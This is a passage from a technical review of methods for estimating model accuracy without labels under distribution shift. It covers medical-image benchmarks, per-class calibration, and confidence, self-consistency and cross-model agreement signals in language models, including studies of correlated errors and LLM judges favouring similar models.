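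Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 X-rays, and the method estimates that 75% of the flags and 95% of the remaining predictions are right. That implies 150 correct flags and 40 missed cases. The model therefore finds 150 of 190 sick patients, or 79%, and its accuracy is 91%.

Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three conditions (fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung) on each of three public collections, then tested each classifier on all three. Averaged over the methods, accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on the collection a classifier was trained on and by about 5 points on the others. The extended version of ATC did best overall. AC gave very poor estimates of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

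They then simulated a spurious feature by adding two white bars to the sides of some images. In training, the bars matched the diagnosis 80% of the time, so most images with fluid had them and most without fluid did not. As they made mismatched images more common, accuracy and the estimates both fell, but the estimates stayed too high. When mismatched images were rarer than in training, the estimates were too low.

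This resembles the task on which Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is exact. But their proof requires that the classifier make mistakes only on the misleading examples, and real X-ray classifiers also make mistakes on images where the bars match the diagnosis.

Every method performed poorly when the researchers varied the share of patients with the disease, originally 38%, between 5% and 95%. To see why, suppose a model detects 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only a tenth are sick, that falls to 50%. The estimators can detect the change only if false alarms have lower confidence than correct flags.

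The failure reflects the choice of methods more than the difficulty of the problem. Flühmann and colleagues created this shift by resampling the test images by class, which produces pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues' method, which estimates the new class frequencies from the confusion matrix, suits this case, but the benchmark doesn't include it. A hospital could rely on that method only if it knew that nothing but the class frequencies had changed.

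### MOVAL and class imbalance

The largest recent comparison is Li and colleagues' October 2026 study of MOVAL, their open-source tool for estimating a model's performance. They report 6,572 test settings, but these cover only 449 distinct shifts. Estimating five measures on each shift gives 2,245 settings, and repeating tests with other training methods or less validation data gives the rest. Of the shifts, 421 are synthetic alterations and 28 are real changes of hospital, scanner or collection. Only seven of the real shifts concern classification, and all seven involve collections of skin-lesion photographs.

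MOVAL applies the idea behind class-specific ATC, calibrating each predicted class separately, to several estimators. Ordinary temperature scaling can make a model's overall confidence match its accuracy while its confidence on every class is wrong. Suppose that 90% of a model's predictions are of a common class, with 92% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 10% are of a rare class, with 62% confidence and 80% accuracy. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 89%, so AC is exact. If the model predicts the two classes equally often on the target, with the same confidence and accuracy on each as before, its accuracy is 85% but AC estimates 77%.

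Correcting each class separately would fix this example, but it would not be enough if the shift also changed accuracy within a predicted class, as in the example of the 90% detector. This is probably why per-class calibration helped only modestly when Li and colleagues' target set contained just the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes.

The gain from class-specific calibration is larger for measures that treat classes individually. On average across the classification tests, it lowered the error in estimated F1-score from 21.3 to 14.0 points and the error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points. Accuracy is also a weak measure when one class is very common, because a model that always predicts that class can score close to 100%.

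Li and colleagues got their best results by averaging the calibrated probabilities from three estimators. On the skin-lesion collections, this combination's accuracy estimates were off by 3.9 points, compared with 6.9 for ATC after temperature scaling and 20.8 for AC. Over all three classification tasks, its error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. They used different combinations for different tasks and measures, and someone with a new task has no target labels to guide that choice.

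An estimator can be accurate on synthetic shifts and much less accurate on real ones, as Li and colleagues found with brain scans. The task is to outline stroke damage in MRI scans, and the estimators predict the F1-score of the outlines. The combined method was off by 2.1 points on scans that the researchers altered by computer and by 25.5 on scans from twelve other scanners. ATC was off by 15.3 and 40.5 points in the same two tests, and AC by 23.2 and 51.8. The combined method beats the others on real scanners, but an error of 25 points is too large for deciding whether to use a model. Li and colleagues didn't test agreement-on-the-line, which they plan to add.

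### What each estimator requires

The table lists what a user needs to get an accuracy estimate or, for disagreement discrepancy, an upper bound on the error.

| Estimator | Labels | Models | Training for each new target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | None | One | None |
| DoC, ATC | Source validation data | One | None |
| Class-specific ATC | Source validation data for every class | One | None |
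| Nuclear norm, MaNo | Examples of other shifts | One | None |
| Disagreement | None | Two | None |
| ALine-D | Source validation data | At least three | None |
| Projection Norm | Examples of other shifts | One | One or two fine-tuning runs |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Source validation data | One | Several critics |

AC itself needs no labels, but calibrating the model beforehand requires labelled source data. DoC and ATC use the source data only once, to compute an average or a threshold, so a developer can send a hospital the model and that number without sharing patient records. Training a critic requires source inputs for each new target set.

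Plain disagreement doubles the compute needed for training. ALine-D needs even more, unless the developer uses copies of a single network saved during training. On CIFAR-10.1, using such copies roughly doubled ALine-D's error, but the error was still lower than that of AC, DoC or plain disagreement.

The estimators also differ in how many target inputs they need. AC, ATC and disagreement are simple averages or shares, so a few hundred inputs are enough, while Projection Norm needs 1,000 to 2,000. Class-specific methods need enough source data for each class. Li and colleagues suggest about 60 validation examples per class, and recommend sharing parameters between similar classes when some are too rare.

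They also advise users to review the model manually when estimated performance drops below the acceptable level, different confidence scores give very different estimates, or predicted class frequencies move far from those in the validation data. For severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small target sample to check the calibration and redo it if necessary.

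## Confidence and agreement in language models

The estimators described so far assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text instead, so a question can have many acceptable answers, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Researchers have adapted both confidence and agreement to this setting, mostly to decide whether to trust a single answer and less often to estimate accuracy on a whole task.

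### The signals when a model writes text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, we can measure confidence much as we do for a classifier, by rescaling the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one and taking the largest. For a free-text answer, the product of the token probabilities is a poor measure of confidence, because it shrinks as the answer gets longer and because the model's probability is split between different wordings of the same answer.

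Stated confidence avoids this problem by asking the model for a numerical confidence rating along with its answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct.

Self-consistency randomly samples several answers to the same question from one model and measures the share that match the most common answer. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, then measures how widely they spread over the groups. In both methods, the samples come from the same weights, so they resemble Bahi's repeated runs of one frozen network more than they resemble an ensemble. Comparing answers from different language models is closer to measuring the disagreement rate of separately trained classifiers.

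### One answer or a whole task

Studies of single answers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

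Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in five, so the AUROC is 0.83. Average confidence (AC) estimates an accuracy of 70%, while the actual accuracy is 60%. Halving every confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the AC estimate to 35%.

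Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a real case of this. DeepSeek Flash's P(True) scores had an AUROC of 0.920 on trivia questions. The scores averaged 77.6%, but the model's accuracy was 90.9%, so AC would have underestimated accuracy by 13 points.

AC can also be exact when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and gets 60% of them right has an AUROC of 0.5. A high AUROC therefore helps in estimating accuracy only if something else sets the level of the estimate, such as the source threshold in Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Results on single answers are most directly useful for estimating accuracy when a study also reports the mean score and the accuracy.

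### Stated confidence against repeated samples

Meyer and colleagues published their comparison in September 2026. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and dropped one question with a disputed answer. Each model stated its confidence with its answer, then rated the answer again in a separate P(True) step. It also answered each question three more times, and the agreement score was the share of those answers that matched the original.

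| AUROC | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement of three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The comparison also puts agreement at some disadvantage, because a score based on three samples has only four possible values and produces many ties. None of the AUROCs is precise, because there were so few wrong answers.

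Stated confidence would also have given good accuracy estimates here, because AC's error can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE), which was 2.9% for DeepSeek and 4.8% for Sonnet. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the P(True) request in two ways, keeping the answers fixed, scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4 to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy for 12 models on standard and hard tasks. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones. Difference of confidences (DoC), with the standard tasks as its source, would subtract the 20-point gap but still overestimate accuracy on the hard tasks by about 22 points. Language models' stated confidence thus falls too little when the task gets harder, as image classifiers' softmax confidence does.

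### The July 2026 audit of self-consistency

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement among samples on a much larger scale. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano.

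Agreement and correctness were positively related in every test, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, 77% of gpt-4.1's results had at least 80% agreement, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

The table gives Ding's averages in percent. We can use them to see how well mean agreement would estimate accuracy, although that was not Ding's goal. "With reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to work through the problem before answering.

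| Model | GPQA agreement | GPQA accuracy | AIME agreement | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 76 | 40 | 39 | 23 |
| mini | 82 | 52 | 46 | 24 |
| mini, with reasoning | 79 | 58 | 61 | 44 |
| gpt-4.1 | 89 | 48 | 46 | 17 |

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the majority answer was right. The estimate is 16 to 41 points too high in every case. It would also rank gpt-4.1 above mini on GPQA, although mini was slightly more accurate.

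Some of the agreement reflected the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the content of gpt-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of questions, and mini's for only 35%. A model that favours a certain letter when uncertain will give the same answer repeatedly, whether or not it is correct.

The audit has several limits. The gpt-4.1 models date from April 2025, so their error rates don't describe current systems. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. However, Ding's smaller rerun with fixed versions again found higher agreement for gpt-4.1 than for mini at equal accuracy. A few GPQA questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, which makes some correct answers look like confident mistakes.

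Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Opus 4.7, had the highest agreement among its samples (94%) but was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 14 of the questions both answered, and they gave the same wrong answer on ten of those. About five matches would be expected by chance, allowing for each model's preferred letters.

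### Mistakes that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer when both answer a question incorrectly. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other 349 models on 12,032.

When two models both answered a question incorrectly on the HELM leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even after adjusting for company. In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés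 and job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

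$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities match. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that chance would be if each model put its average probability for the right option on that option in every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. For two fully confident models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or 65.3%. If they agree on 76% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.31.

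Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so this result is not fully independent confirmation of theirs. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the trend in both studies. As models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and good models will tend to give the same "wrong" answer to them.

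Shared mistakes matter for accuracy estimation because developers often use one model's answers in place of missing labels. The estimated accuracy is then the rate at which the tested model agrees with this judge. Its error is

$$\text{estimate}-\text{accuracy}=P(\text{same wrong answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

This resembles ATC's balance condition, since two kinds of mistake have to cancel. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%. They are both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%, and only the model is right on 5%. If a third of their joint mistakes match, the estimate is 55 + 5 = 60%, which is exact. If 60% of them match, as on HELM, the estimate is 55 + 9 = 64%.

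The same overlap inflates the estimate far more on a harder task. If the judge's accuracy falls to 50% and the model's to 30%, they might both be right on 25% of questions and both wrong on 45%. If 60% of their joint mistakes match, the estimate is 25 + 27 = 52%, which is 22 points above the model's actual accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underestimated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (an average correlation of 0.84), and the link remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the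 same questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%.

### Detecting shared mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried to find the mistakes that agreement hides. In their November study, pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged whether fixed claims were true. False agreement is the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, it equals

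$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term comes from the error rates alone, and the second from the tendency to err on the same claims. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, false agreement is 4% + 4.8% = 8.8%.

The researchers read each model's judgement both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to predict truth from the model's internal activations. False agreement was 9.1% for one type of probe, the mass-mean probe, and 13.3% for the answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower error rates, since the probes' mistakes were at least as correlated as the answers' mistakes.

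Pairing models from different families did not help much either. With these probes, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, based on logistic regression, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

Gorbett and colleagues also divide false agreement by whether a contradiction exposes it. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share a mistake that can be detected without labels. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, they make what the paper calls a shared flip, which looks exactly like correct agreement.

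Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check gives a lower bound of 6% on false agreement but misses the other four cases. On three of the four datasets with such pairs, it detected only 5 to 39% of the probes' shared mistakes. It detected a larger share of the shared mistakes in the models' answers, partly because the models were biased towards saying yes. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled judgements aren't enough to determine the rate of shared flips. This is the identifiability problem again, because swapping which claim is true changes the accuracy but not the data.

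Another approach ranks the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false, so that a person can check the most suspicious ones. The table gives the AUROC for three ranking methods. Under the margin score, a claim is suspicious if it lies close to either probe's decision boundary.

| Ranking method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the target dataset | 0.824 | 0.728 |
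| Detector trained on other datasets | 0.641 | 0.657 |
| Margin score | 0.705 | 0.773 |

With both types of probe, the margin score beat a detector trained on other datasets. Gorbett and colleagues call the margin score label-free, but it is calculated from probes trained on labelled claims, apparently from the same dataset. The transferred detector used probes that were also trained on the other datasets, so the comparison favours the margin score. Transfer was also unreliable, with 67 of 428 tests using mass-mean probes scoring below chance.

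A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ranking the claims by the models' logistic probes, which were trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached about 0.90 on the mistakes that mass-mean probes shared. More accurate probes were therefore more useful than a detector built for shared mistakes.

### Where agreement helps

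Disagreement between models is still a good reason to check their outputs more closely. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on specific applications, describes a wrong translation that had passed the checks. The error was discovered when a second model, which was being tried only to save money, produced a different result.

A second model is most useful when it can correctly answer questions that the first can't. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of small models in which the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Where the accuracies differed by more than five points, a simple comparison of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.90 on school mathematics problems. Semantic entropy, which used ten samples from the first model alone, reached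 0.61 and 0.73. Part of the gain on mathematics came from one checker that solved 90% of the problems, so comparing answers with its answers was almost the same as comparing them with the correct ones.

They also developed a cheaper signal, cross-model perplexity, for which the checker only reads the answer. If $p_t$ is the probability it gives to the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, the score is

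$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Gorbett and Jana predict whether a model's answer is correct by measuring the answer's perplexity under a second model. If the second model gives an answer's two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. On MMLU, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, and pairs of similar-sized models from different families worked well. But when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia, where the two were almost equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

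*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence for using a second model. It studies wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. These errors did not become rarer in larger models. Semantic entropy treats repetition as certainty, so, as expected, it detected them poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B did.

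This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' figure of 60%, which covers only questions that both models got wrong and had just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those the second model answered correctly. They also trained probes on one question set and tested them on another. Adding a probe on the second model's activations raised the AUROC on repeated mistakes by 0.05 to 0.10.

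Self-consistency can also save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms. The rule used 60% fewer samples, and the majority answer was wrong no more often. Stopping early does not reduce accuracy even when the consensus is wrong, because more samples would only repeat the same wrong answer.

### Accuracy on a whole new task

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, directly estimated the accuracy of four models of up to 13 billion parameters, using 91 datasets. They gave each model a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, then estimated its accuracy on the rest of the task. Their own method trains a small second model, the meta-model, on tasks with known accuracy to predict accuracy from the whole distribution of confidences on a task. They then apply the meta-model to tasks it has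 not seen.

The table gives the MAE in points for two of the four language models. "Mean of other tasks" is the average accuracy on the labelled tasks and uses no data from the new task. The meta-model here is XGBoost.

| Model and tasks | Mean of other tasks | AC | ATC | Meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, MMLU subjects | 4.3 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 |
| OPT-13B, other multiple choice | 11.5 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 2.5 |
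| LLaMA-13B, MMLU subjects | 9.9 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, other multiple choice | 11.4 | 8.6 | 24.1 | 11.5 |

The low errors for OPT-13B on MMLU are weak evidence that the methods work. Its accuracy there was 26.8%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so any estimate near chance would have a low error. LLaMA-13B is a better test because its accuracy was about 50% on the other multiple-choice tasks, and there the meta-model did no better than using the mean accuracy on other tasks as the estimate. ATC failed throughout, presumably because a threshold fitted on one task doesn't suit another. Across all settings, Fu and colleagues found the meta-model about as accurate as an estimate from 40 labelled examples of the new task, and no method was reliable in every setting.

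More recent results are better for ATC. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates the accuracy of nine language models on unfamiliar benchmarks from the uncertainty of each token they write. ATC's MAE was 8 to 9 points when its score was the highest token entropy in an answer, and 14 to 17 when it was the mean entropy. The paper's own estimator learns from labelled benchmarks, and its error depended on which ones it learned from. With one group, the error was 3 to 13 points for eight of the models, and with another it was 9 to 19.

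*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between samples to calibrate confidence for new data without labels. When the language of the mathematics problems changed, the average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. AC would therefore be off by at most 8 points on average. The method's formal guarantee does not cover such shifts.

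Ranking domains by a model's accuracy is easier than predicting the accuracy itself. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used language models to predict the mistakes of four text classifiers in 15 domains. The resulting rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted mistakes matched the classifiers' real ones, though a user can't check that match without labels.

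None of these studies shows that its test data were new to the language models. Fu and colleagues held tasks out from the meta-model and avoided models trained to follow instructions, to limit overlap with the test sets. The pretraining text could still have included similar questions. Saxena and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned models come closer to the usual set-up because the fine-tuning data provide a definite source distribution, but the foundation model's pretraining data may have included the target domain.
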